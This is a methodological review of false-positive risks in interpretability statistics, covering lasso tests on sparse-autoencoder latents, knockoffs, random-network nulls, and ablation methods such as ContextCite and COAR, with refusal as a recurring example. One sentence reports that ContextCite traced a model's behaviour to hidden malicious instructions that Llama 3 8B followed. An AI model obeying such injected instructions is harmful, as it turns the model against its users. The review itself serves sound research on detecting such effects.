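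Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether autoencoder training causes dense latents. At a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, they took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens, removed their directions from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The density therefore comes mainly from the model's activations.

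Sun and colleagues found that some of these latents track position in a sentence, some make words that start with a particular letter more likely, and some adjust the model's confidence in its next word. They explained fewer than half of the latents.

A densely active latent can be a single strong cause, so finding one does not show that the signal is dense. Its activation usually varies more across prompts than a rare latent's, so the lasso can detect its effect more easily. Pairs of opposite latents do raise the count, because the autoencoder uses two latents for one line in activation space. Activity filters like Enkhbayar's also favour dense latents, because they tend to drop rare latents, even those with large effects when active.

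### Counting in neurons, latents or principal components

As with recoded economic controls, the number of non-zero coefficients depends on the units. Refusal shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the refusal score is exactly r · h, the activation along one direction. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction and error e gives

r · h = Σ fₖ (r · dₖ) + r · b + r · e

where fₖ is the activity of latent k, dₖ is the direction it writes, and b is a constant. The coefficient of latent k is r · dₖ, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so even an unrelated latent would typically have a coefficient of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, with a random sign. A behaviour with one cause in activation space can therefore have thousands of small coefficients among 16,384 latents. If the signs really are random, these coefficients mostly add noise to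 a test, with little bias.

Principal components are uncorrelated directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. A refusal direction may need many of them too, but because they are uncorrelated in the data used to compute them, leaving some out does not bias the coefficients of the rest. However, researchers usually want to test something they can name, and Sun and colleagues found that even the latents that reconstruct the first component were generally hard to interpret.

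Individual neurons are somewhat less arbitrary than random directions. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one model with its most similar unit in another. The average correlation between matched units fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after a random rotation, and a drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A count of neurons therefore partly reflects real structure, but the best rotation they could find gave better matches than the original neurons.

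For SAE latents, the count can also depend on how the autoencoder divides up a feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An autoencoder may cover the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. In one of the paper's simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million latents represented only 3 million distinct features.

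Splitting like this would create the most harmful kind of dense signal for a coefficient test. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.5 for refusal, and an autoencoder splits it evenly among 100 latents that are active one at a time, each with a strength of about 0.05. Let latent j have a true coefficient of zero and a correlation of 0.3 with the original feature, so its correlation with each of the 100 is about 0.03. With 1,000 prompts, double selection will probably miss nearly all of them. Their contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to a bias of about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in latent j's estimated coefficient. If the noise has variance 1, a 5% test will wrongly reject the null hypothesis about 99% of the time. Without the split, the lasso would easily find the original feature, and the bias would disappear.

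Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real autoencoders split features on this scale. In their experiments, autoencoders soon stopped adding useful latents when the feature also varied in intensity, a setup that may be more realistic.

The latents may also change from one training run to another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that training on 5 million tokens gives much of the reconstruction quality of training on 500 million, but the latents become reproducible only with more data. Two autoencoders with similar reconstruction quality could therefore give different counts of the latents involved in the same behaviour.

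### Which behaviours are close to the dense case

Some of the best evidence that a behaviour has few causes comes from subject-verb agreement in MLP neurons, but 200 neurons is still a large number for a coefficient test. With 1,000 prompts and 459,000 candidate neurons, √n / log p is about 2.4, and even n / log p is only 77. Raising √n / log p to 200 would take about 6.8 million prompts. Approximate sparsity would hold if a handful of strong neurons accounted for nearly all the variation. They might, but high faithfulness is not enough to establish that they do.

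Naming state capitals may be such a case. In 50 questions like the one about Dallas, Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron's activity between zero and twice its normal value, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The neuron clearly has a strong effect, but many weaker neurons could also contribute, because changing an answer only requires closing the gap between the top two candidates.

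Density is not a serious obstacle for attention heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 in total, so if a researcher summarises each as one number, ordinary regression on 1,000 prompts can include them all.

The science questions and the name-completion task look much closer to the dense case when the units are neurons or latents, because different units drive the model's behaviour on different prompts.

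Refusal probably also comes close to depending on many weak features, at least for SAE latents and a varied set of prompts. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 latents (out of 16,384) whose firing rates rose most. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists. Latents that become active together and push refusal in the same direction would produce the aligned signs that cause the most bias. However, the cut-off of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a higher firing rate is only an association. Joad and colleagues steered with the top ten latents combined into one direction, so it remains unknown how many of the shared latents affect refusal individually.

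## Probing studies: coefficients fitted to observed activations

Most probing studies that fit a lasso to SAE latents use it only to rank them, and a ranking has no false-positive rate. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, for example, looks for latents that distinguish civil from uncivil remarks at council meetings. It starts with about 16,000 latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B, or 131,000 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and keeps the 16 to 256 whose average activity differs most between the two classes. An L1-penalised logistic regression, which is a lasso for yes-or-no outcomes, then ranks those. The researchers choose latents from the ranking by hand and use them to steer a model, without computing a p-value for any coefficient.

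Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, also rank latents by lasso coefficient, but try to remove some confounding first. In one of their examples, talk of national parks predicts a politician's party because some states have much more public land than others, although parks are not a partisan issue. To correct for this, they subtract each group's average from the latents and the outcome before running the lasso, and give rare groups more weight. They tested the method on synthetic comparisons with known differences, using F1, which combines precision and recall. When the relevant topics were rare, subtracting the averages raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.38, and adding the extra weight raised it to 0.53. Confounding can therefore distort a ranking as well as a test. This method works only for variables that the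 researcher can name, so it cannot adjust for hundreds of weak latents.

### Studies that do run tests

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, go on to test coefficients. Their method, HypotheSAEs, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder with about 1,000 latents on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each text.
2. Run a lasso for the outcome, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 latents have non-zero coefficients.
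3. Have a language model describe each selected latent in words, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".
4. Have a language model mark which held-out texts fit each description, and regress the outcome on all 20 sets of marks.
5. Count a description as significant if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

Across news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 descriptions were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three competing methods. The lasso makes its selection on different texts from those used for the tests, so the selection does not distort the p-values.

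Other studies test latents one at a time, without a lasso. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) takes 24,576 latents in GPT-2 small and compares each one's average activity on prompts where the model completes a sentence with the right name with its average on prompts where the model fails. It applies the Holm correction for multiple tests and uses logistic regression only to predict failures.

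Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 concepts, each recorded as present or absent in a text, using as few as several hundred texts. The procedure limits the probability of k or more false rejections, for a k the researcher chooses. In Carlson's main example, an experimenter shows a piece of information to some people, chosen at random, and tests which concepts become more common in their replies. The concepts are the outcomes, and random assignment makes the treatment independent of everything else about the people. Each difference in averages is therefore unbiased however many other concepts the treatment affects, so the test does not require sparsity.

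| Study | Use of the lasso | Null hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* | Ranks latents | None for the coefficients |
| Xu and colleagues | Ranks latents | None for the coefficients |
| Movva and colleagues | Selects 20 latents | A description adds nothing to the other 19 |
| Enkhbayar | Compares latents with knockoffs | A latent adds nothing to the other 511 |
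| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | None | A latent's average activity is the same in both groups |
| Carlson | None | A concept is equally common in both groups |

None of these studies tests the full-model null for all of an autoencoder's latents. HypotheSAEs comes closest to the usual practice of selecting and then testing, but its p-values are for coefficients in a submodel of 20 descriptions. Suppose one description closely tracked latent j from the earlier example with a = b = 0.3, and the other 19 captured almost none of the 2,000 weak latents. Latent j's full-model coefficient is zero, but with a continuous outcome and 4,400 held-out texts (the size of the test set of headlines), the description's estimated coefficient would be centred 5.5 standard errors from zero. Even at the 0.0025 level, the test would reject about 99% of the time.

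In the speech data, the choice of submodel affected whether some descriptions were significant. When Movva and colleagues generated 100 descriptions instead of 20, the number of significant ones rose from 15 to 33, which suggests that partisan language depends on more than a handful of features. After they added counts of phrases that an earlier study had linked to each party, 28 of the 33 remained significant. The other five may have been proxies for those phrases, or the larger regression may have estimated their coefficients less precisely.

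Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this kind of bias. With 24,576 latents, the Holm correction's strictest cut-off is about 4.75 standard errors. Tested alone, latent j would pass it about 2% of the time with 1,000 prompts and almost always with 10,000. Rejecting the null hypothesis in the table would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that latent j matters once the other latents are held fixed.

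### More latents than prompts

HypotheSAEs had between 8,800 and 200,000 training texts for roughly 1,000 latents, so ordinary regression on all the latents would have been possible. Researchers who study a language model's own latents often have more latents than prompts, and many filter the latents first.

Filtering makes ordinary regression possible but omits variables, just as the lasso does. In the a = b = 0.3 example, suppose a researcher keeps latent j and 511 of the other 2,000 latents, chosen without looking at the refusal scores. About three-quarters of the omitted-variable bias remains. With 1,000 prompts, an ordinary 5% test of latent j wrongly rejects the full-model null about 28% of the time. With 4,096 prompts, it does so about 96% of the time, even though that many prompts would allow a valid test with all 2,001 latents included.

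Enkhbayar also used 4,096 sentences and kept 512 latents, but started with 32,768. The dataset has about 67,000 training texts, so ordinary regression on most of the original latents may be feasible after dropping those active on very few texts.

### Correlated latents

Some correlation between latents is unavoidable before the encoder applies its nonlinear function. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so at that stage all 32,768 latents are weighted sums of the same 512 numbers. A latent's squared correlations with all latents, including itself, must therefore add up to at least 32,768/512 = 64 on average. A genetic variant's LD score is the same kind of sum. The nonlinear function then sets most latents to zero on most inputs, which can weaken these correlations considerably, depending on the autoencoder and the prompts.

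The autoencoder's design can prevent one version of the most harmful case, in which correlated latents all push the outcome in the same direction. HypotheSAEs keeps a fixed number of latents active on each text, so if every active latent raised the outcome by the same amount, the total would be the same for every text and could not bias any coefficient. A smaller group of related latents, such as those for different kinds of dangerous request, could still cause bias because the number active varies between texts.

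Latents that follow the leading principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, may form one such group. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 3.9% of Pythia-70M's working latents exceed the paper's cut-off for alignment with this direction, the highest share among nine models. Latents that share this direction are likely to rise and fall together, but they bias a test only if the direction is also related to the outcome.

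### Weak effects and links between latents

How the researcher sets the penalty determines whether weak effects fall below it. HypotheSAEs adjusts the penalty to leave 20 latents, so the penalty excludes any latent weaker than roughly the twentieth strongest, however many of the excluded latents matter. The length of the list therefore doesn't indicate how sparse the effects are. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* uses cross-validation, which usually gives a smaller penalty, but only after discarding all but at most 256 latents.

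Double selection and CorrT can still work with a dense signal if only a few other latents help to predict the tested one. SAE training limits how many latents are active on each input, but not how many help to predict a given latent, so researchers have to check this condition. They can regress latent j on all the others across a large set of unscored prompts, then repeat the regression with only the ten best predictors. If those ten explain nearly as much of latent j's variance as the full set does, its row of the precision matrix is close to sparse. In the a = b = 0.3 example, all 2,000 predictors explain 8% of the variance, and any ten explain about 0.04%.

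The opposite problem arises when the controls predict the tested feature too well. In the experiments in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, a text's full embedding almost perfectly predicted whether the tested concept was strongly or weakly present, so controlling for it left almost no variation in the concept to study. Similarly, regressing one latent on 1,999 others with only 1,000 prompts leaves no variation in that latent.

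### Noise estimates and yes-or-no labels

Many probing studies use yes-or-no labels. As noted earlier, understated noise should cause few false positives with such labels if the prompts are independent, but omitted-variable bias remains. That bias is harder to detect than with a continuous score because a label contains less information. If the a = b = 0.3 model described the log-odds of refusal instead of a continuous score, a 5% test of latent j alone would reject about 27% of the time with 1,000 prompts, compared with 75% for the score. With 4,096 prompts, it would reject about 77% of the time.

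Logistic coefficients also shrink when the regression omits features that are unrelated to the tested one. If the omitted features add a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 3 to the log-odds, the coefficient of an included latent falls to about half its full-model value. This causes no false positives, because a coefficient of zero stays at zero. However, coefficient sizes are not comparable between regressions that include different latents.

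Standard errors can be too small when texts are related, even if the labels are binary. The test set has about 12,000 speeches, but Congress has only 535 voting members, each with one party label. An ordinary logistic regression treats the speeches as independent. Suppose each member gave about 22 speeches and a description's marks had a correlation of 0.1 between two speeches by the same member. The true standard error would then be about 1.8 times the reported one, and a test at the 0.0025 level would reject a true null about 9% of the time. Grouping the speeches by speaker when computing standard errors would correct this. Researchers who generate several prompts from one template face the same problem.

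### Are the unselected latents noise?

Enkhbayar's knockoff study is the most direct attempt to control false discoveries among SAE latents. It fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. For each latent, it then computed a statistic W, the absolute value of the latent's coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected the 129 latents with W of at least 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 latents had W of −0.158 or lower. If the knockoffs are valid, the selection includes about 12 false discoveries at most, and roughly 117 of the 129 latents are informative.

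Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second claim does not follow, because controlling the false discovery rate limits errors among the selected latents, not how many informative latents the procedure misses. In the earlier refusal example, knockoffs would usually select none of the 400 weak latents, so by Enkhbayar's reasoning all 400 would be noise.

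The signs of the W statistics give a rough minimum for the number of informative latents. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for the other 180. A null latent is equally likely to have a positive or a negative W, so if all 180 were null, about 180 of the positive ones would be null too. That leaves about 152 informative latents, or 30% of the total, with a standard error of about 19. The number would be higher if some of the 180 were informative or had a W of exactly zero.

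Most of those 152 latents are probably already selected. Among latents with W between −0.158 and 0.158, positive values outnumber the rest by at most 34, which is less than two standard errors. So the signs alone are only weak evidence that any particular group of unselected latents is informative.

They do not support the noise claim either, because the same count could arise if all 512 latents were informative. A latent whose true effect is slightly more than one standard error beats an independent, equally precise knockoff about 65% of the time, or about 332 times in 512. The largest values of W are too large for every effect to be that weak, but a mixture of strong and very weak effects could produce the same pattern. The study therefore gives a minimum of about 150 informative latents and no useful maximum.

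The way Enkhbayar built the knockoffs makes missed latents more likely. A latent with variance v has a correlation of 1 − s/v with its knockoff. The value of s is the same for all 512 latents and cannot be much more than twice their smallest variance. If the smallest variance were 0.05, a latent with variance 1 would have a correlation of about 0.9 with its knockoff, which would make the two hard to distinguish in the regression.

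Enkhbayar also interprets the five most negative statistics, from −0.445 to −0.297, as evidence of latents that encode misleading patterns. But about half of null latents have a negative W, and some will be well below zero by chance.

The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is weak evidence too, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. The main text describes a classifier with all 1,024 latents and knockoffs. An unpenalised least-squares classifier with that many columns of random numbers would correctly label about 72% of its 4,096 training sentences. The lasso penalty reduces this kind of overfitting, but accuracy on new sentences would be a much better measure.

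### Gaussian copies of latents that are usually zero

The knockoff guarantee depends on copies that match the latents' joint distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances. One of the latents with the highest W is active on only 5.2% of sentences, while its copy is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. Enkhbayar claims that the control of false discoveries requires no assumption of normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that the guarantee relies on this Gaussian approximation.

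The mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose that latents j and k are active on the same 10% of sentences but with unrelated strengths, and that the outcome depends only on whether k is active. Once k's value is known, j gives no further information about the outcome, so j is null. But the regression uses the strength of k's activity, which is an imperfect measure of whether k is active, so including j's strength improves the prediction. If both strengths follow the same exponential distribution, a linear regression gives j and k equal coefficients. The Gaussian copy of j is a weighted sum of the real latents plus random noise, so it doesn't improve the prediction once they are in the regression, and its coefficient is zero. With enough data, j's estimated coefficient will almost always be larger in magnitude than its copy's.

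Researchers could reduce this problem by adding on-off indicators for the latents to the regression, or by building copies that reproduce the zeros. They could also measure it by simulating outcomes from the recorded latents and counting how often null latents beat their copies.

Enkhbayar discarded 32,256 latents before testing, which creates a separate problem. The filter did not use the sentiment labels, so it does not bias the comparison between a latent and its copy. But the selected latents can be proxies for discarded ones, and no choice of copies for the remaining 512 would reveal this. Low average activity is also a poor reason to assume a latent is irrelevant, since two of the ten latents with the highest W are active on less than 7% of sentences.

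### Comparisons with randomly weighted networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a null based on the network itself. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The equivalent check for a language model is to run the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If T is a measure such as probe accuracy, and B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

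p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is just under 0.01.

The paper tried this on three tasks. Probes on BERT, an early language model, predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences far better than chance at every layer, but the trained network did not do significantly better than the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the trained network's middle layers did significantly better. For the locations of places, a probe on the input embeddings of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

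Comparing trained networks with random ones catches the common mistake of crediting a network with computing something that the probe could read from the input words. Random layers still pass on much of the information about which words a text contains, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about sentiment. The comparison also accounts for a flexible probe's ability to fit noise, provided that the researcher treats both kinds of network identically. The same check would be useful for Enkhbayar's result. If autoencoders trained on random versions of Pythia-70M also yielded about 129 selected latents, the number would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

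Omitted-variable bias is harder to catch by comparison with random networks because the trained features themselves can cause it. Suppose training creates 2,000 weak latents that are related to both latent j and refusal, as in the a = b = 0.3 example. A random network lacks those latents, so its coefficients lack the bias they cause. If those coefficients are centred on zero with the usual standard error, comparing latent j's coefficient with them gives the same 75% false-positive rate as comparing it with zero. The random networks would reproduce only the part of the bias that came from the input words.

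A random network also has no counterpart to latent j, because an autoencoder trained on different activations learns different latents and numbers them arbitrarily. Researchers can compare overall accuracy, the number of selected latents or the largest coefficient, but none of these comparisons gives a valid p-value for one particular latent. The paper draws a related distinction between estimation error and measuring a quantity other than the one the claim is about. According to the paper, explicit nulls address much of the second problem but not all of it.

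### How to measure the error rate on real activations

No published study appears to have planted a dense signal in real activations and measured the size of lasso-based coefficient tests. The claim that such tests produce too many false positives in probing is therefore an inference from the theory, the simulations and what researchers know about latents. Three studies come fairly close:

- *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) simulates DNA sequences with 32 short patterns, 16 of which affect the outcomes, and checks tests of a network's units against the known answer. Half the patterns matter, but there are few of them and each has a strong effect.
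- *Excess Separability* (2026) uses synthetic activations to check probes that detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. When analysts simply reported how far a probe beat a control, the false-positive rate depended on the size of the control. A version that refits the probe under a permutation null kept its nominal rate in two different simulators. It tests the probe as a whole, not individual coefficients.
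- *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* generates outcomes that depend on every dimension of real text embeddings. With a true average effect of 5, controlling for the full embeddings gave an average bias of about 4, and removing information about the treatment from them reduced this to between 1 and 1.6. The study uses random forests instead of lassos and reports bias, not how often a test rejects.

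A direct measurement would combine real latents with chosen coefficients:

1. Record the latents on about 100,000 prompts. No refusal scores are necessary.
2. Pick several hundred latents to test, including rare ones, and set the coefficient of each to zero in turn.
3. Give non-zero coefficients to 5, 50, 400 or all of the other latents, and scale them so that the signal always explains the same share of the outcome's variance. Otherwise a denser signal would also be a stronger one, as in Zhu and Bradic's simulations.
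4. Repeat this with random signs, and with signs that match each latent's correlation with the tested one.
5. Add noise to get a continuous score, and generate a yes-or-no version as well.
6. Draw 2,000 samples of 1,000 prompts, run each test on all of them, and count the rejections. If the true size is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is about half a percentage point.

Researchers could take more realistic coefficients from models fitted to real refusal scores. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, spreads an effect over correlated latents and so gives a dense signal, while a lasso fitted to the same scores gives a sparse one. Running the simulation with both sets of coefficients would show how much the false-positive rate depends on whether the signal is assumed to be dense or sparse, which may not be possible to determine from the scores alone.

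A quick calculation can identify the latents most at risk before anyone runs the full simulation. If the lassos select nothing, the bias in latent j's coefficient is

Σ γₖ Cov(fⱼ, fₖ) / Var(fⱼ)

where fⱼ is the activity of latent j and the sum covers all the other latents. The recorded activations supply every term except the coefficients γₖ, so a researcher can compute the bias for thousands of latents under each set of planted coefficients.

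Varying the number of prompts would help identify the cause of any excess rejections. A rejection rate that stays roughly constant as the number of prompts grows would suggest understated noise. A rate that rises with the number of prompts, but stays near 5% when the signs are random, would suggest omitted-variable bias. Rejections that occur mainly for rare latents, even when the signal is sparse, would suggest a poor normal approximation.

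## Attribution studies: random ablations and gradients

Attribution studies change something in a model or its input and measure the effect on the output. Some fit a lasso to the results, as probing studies do, but in attribution studies the researcher decides what to remove on each run. This control eliminates one cause of false positives but leaves others.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, estimate which parts of a supplied text led a language model to a particular response. Their method has five steps:

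1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal probability. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened texts.
3. For each shortened text, compute the probability p that the model would give its original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the log-odds from a list of which sources remained.
5. Read each source's weight as its attribution score.

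One example, about the weather in Antarctica, uses a text with 98 sentences and only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 runs. The lasso succeeds because two sentences account for nearly all the variation and the model's probability for a fixed response contains no random noise.

The evidence for sparsity comes from an experiment with news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and called it relevant if the probability of the response changed by a factor of at least two. Few sentences passed, even in long texts. But ten sentences that each change the probability by a factor of 1.3 would all fail this test, though together they could change it by a factor of almost 14. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses repeated information. One of the news articles reports the same arrest in three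 sentences, so the arrest is still in the text after any one of them is deleted.

The lasso also predicted the effects of new ablations better than ordinary least squares did when there were few runs. This is weaker evidence of sparsity, since least squares predicts badly whenever the number of runs is close to the number of sources. The weights predicted the effects of ablations less well when the sources were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many individual words, or that words interact more strongly than sentences do.

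Some signals really are sparse. When researchers hid malicious instructions in a text and Llama 3 8B followed them, ContextCite gave the instructions the highest score in 90 of 91 cases.

Small weights are harder to interpret. In an example about an Australian politician's party, the two highest weights were 0.039 and 0.013, and the second belonged to a sentence about freeways and slum clearance. A weight of 0.039 changes the odds of the response by about 4%. ContextCite reports no standard errors, so a reader cannot tell whether either sentence had any effect.

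A non-zero weight doesn't prove that a source matters, either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set the penalty to 0.01. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, a source with no effect will typically have an average product with them of about 0.09 in 32 runs by chance, which is well above the penalty. When two sources explain almost all the variation, the lasso accounts for them and has little left to fit. When dozens of weak sources matter, it can give non-zero weights to as many as 32 sources, selected largely by chance. The penalty here is low enough to admit many irrelevant sources, whereas the penalty in the earlier refusal example was so high that the lasso missed most of the relevant latents.

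### LIME and COAR

ContextCite adapts an idea from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME explains a single prediction by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. It gives more weight to versions that stay close to the original. It uses a lasso to choose a fixed number of words or patches, such as ten, and then refits their weights by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues impose sparsity because readers would struggle to understand an explanation with hundreds of features, and they do not claim that only the chosen features matter.

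Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, randomly ablate a model's internal components. Their method, COAR, sets the weights of a random subset of components to zero, records the output for one input, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then regresses the outputs on which components were zeroed, using ordinary least squares with no sparsity penalty. This requires a lot of computation. For GPT-2, they used 200,000 runs to estimate the effects of 64,512 components.

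| Method | What it removes | How many at a time | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences or words | Each with probability one half | Lasso |
| LIME | Words or image patches | A random number | Lasso to choose features, then least squares |
| COAR | Internal components | A fixed share, from 2.5% to 10% | None |

None of the three methods computes a p-value for a weight. Shah and colleagues calculate a t-statistic for each component, which compares its average effect on two sets of inputs, but they use it only to rank components for editing. The false-positive rates below apply when a researcher adds a significance test of the weights.

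### What randomisation changes

In the probing examples, latent j looked important because it was correlated with other latents that affected refusal. If the researcher chooses which components to ablate by independent coin flips, whether component j is intact is unrelated to the state of every other component. The precision matrix is then known and diagonal, the case where Bradic and colleagues' estimate works for any number of effects. Leaving components out of the regression causes no bias on average. In any particular set of 1,000 runs, two components will still have a chance correlation of about 0.03, which adds noise to the estimates.

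Suppose that 300 components each raise a score by 0.1 when intact, that their effects add up, and that the score has no random noise. A researcher ablates each component half the time in 1,000 runs. Each component then contributes 0.1² × ¼ = 0.0025 to the variance of the score, so all 300 contribute 0.75.

The simplest analysis compares the average score in the roughly 500 runs with component j intact and the 500 without it. The other 299 components vary at random in both groups, so the difference has a standard error of

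√(0.7475 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.055

The true effect is therefore 1.83 standard errors from zero, so a 5% test detects it about 45% of the time. A lasso with the standard penalty scaled to the spread of the scores does worse, giving non-zero weights to only about 18 of the 300 components.

Regression on all 300 components recovers every effect exactly, because the 1,000 runs provide 1,000 noiseless equations in 301 unknowns. Even 301 runs would be enough, if one left everything intact and each of the others ablated a different single component. The weak effects are hard to detect only when the analysis treats the other components as noise.

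Randomisation does not prevent a researcher from understating that noise. Suppose the researcher adds 300 components with no effect and scores each run from a few sampled replies, which adds noise with variance 0.05. Repeating the same ablation would give a noise estimate of about 0.05, but the scores in the one-at-a-time comparison have a variance of 0.80.

| 5% test, 600 components, 1,000 runs | Detects a real effect | False-positive rate |
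|---|---|---|
| One at a time, variance from all the scores | 42% | 5% |
| One at a time, variance from repeated runs | 91% | 62% |
| Regression on all 600 components | 99% | 5% |

The 62% again comes from Zhu and Bradic's formula, with the variance of the undetected effects set to 15 times the noise variance. The problem is worst when the output is deterministic, like the response probabilities in ContextCite. Repeated runs then give identical results, so the estimated noise is zero, and every component comes out significant in a one-at-a-time test that uses this estimate.

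### Random designs with correlated features

Whether random ablations remove features independently depends on how the researcher draws them. LIME does not remove words independently, because it first picks how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. A text that keeps one word is therefore likely to keep many others, and the indicators for whether any two words are kept have a correlation of about 1/3.

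This brings back omitted-variable bias in a severe form. If a text has 300 words that each raise a score by 0.1 and one word with no effect, and LIME's final regression includes ten of these words, each one's weight also includes about 2.4 from the words left out. The weight of the word with no effect is then centred on 2.4, compared with 2.5 for a word with a real effect. These figures ignore that LIME gives more importance to texts close to the original, which changes the numbers but does not in general remove the correlation. Using a separate coin flip to decide whether to keep each word would avoid the bias, as would adding the number of words kept to the regression.

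Fixing the number of ablated components causes a different problem. Suppose that 300 of 301 components each have an effect of 0.1, the remaining one has none, and the researcher keeps exactly 151 components intact on every run. The score is 0.1 times the number of effective components left intact, which is 151 when the ineffective component is ablated and 150 when it is intact. The score therefore depends only on whether the ineffective component is intact. That component appears to have an effect of −0.1, while the other 300 appear to have almost none.

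COAR also ablates a fixed number of components each time, so adding the same constant to every component's weight and adjusting the intercept leaves all its predictions unchanged. Differences between weights are still meaningful, and so are the correlations that Shah and colleagues use to check their predictions. But researchers cannot tell from the data whether any one weight is zero unless they also vary how many components they ablate.

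In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use random ablations of text to learn one coefficient for each attention head, so that they don't have to repeat the ablations for every new response. The coefficient shows how far the head's attention to a passage predicts the effect of deleting it. Randomising the deletions does not randomise the attention patterns, and heads that attend to the same passages have correlated features. A test of one head's coefficient could therefore suffer from the same omitted-variable bias as a probe.

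### Interactions and unnatural inputs

Exact recovery in the example with 300 components requires the components' effects to add up. Suppose instead that components A and B are redundant, so a score falls by 1 only when both are missing. Ablating A alone then has no effect. If the researcher ablates each component at random in half of the runs, B is missing half the time, so ablating A lowers the score by 0.5 on average. With an ablation rate of 5%, the average drop is 0.05.

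All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Rejecting the null hypothesis for A is right if the null is that A has no average effect under random ablation, but it is a false positive if the null is that removing A from the intact model changes nothing. A null hypothesis about an intervention therefore has to specify what happens to the other components.

COAR's results show how much interactions can matter. Shah and colleagues compared the changes that their weights predicted with the actual changes under new random ablations. At the ablation share used for fitting, the average correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories, 0.66 for the language model Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions, and 0.65 for an image classifier, ResNet-50. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from error in estimating so many weights. After a rough correction for this, separate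 effects account for about 80% of the variance in GPT-2's output and about half of the variance in ResNet-50's. Interactions account for the rest, since the outputs contain no random noise.

Ablating one component at a time gave a correlation of 0.34 for ResNet-50, about half of COAR's. But this comparison favours COAR, because the new ablations, like those used to fit COAR, removed 5% of components at once. In another image classifier, weights fitted with 10% of components ablated had a correlation of 0.74 when tested with 10% ablated, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%.

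If features are ablated independently, interactions add noise to the regression but do not bias its estimates of the average effects. A test remains valid in large samples if the researcher estimates the variance from the residuals and allows it to differ between runs.

Unnatural inputs are harder to correct for. Shah and colleagues stress that ablating a component by setting its weights to zero also pushes later activations into patterns the model would not normally produce. Deleting half of a text's sentences can likewise leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. A significant effect may then be real and reproducible but reflect how the model handles damaged input rather than the original. More runs would make the effect more significant without correcting this problem.

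LIME's explanations also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found that the explanations depend on which random versions of the input LIME draws and how close those versions stay to the original, even when the model is very accurate.

### Gradients

Gradient attribution uses the derivative of the output with respect to each latent, which measures how the output changes when that latent changes slightly and the others in the same layer stay fixed. It doesn't require a regression or an assumption of sparsity, and it doesn't use correlations between latents across prompts. In the example with 300 additive components, every derivative is exactly 0.1.

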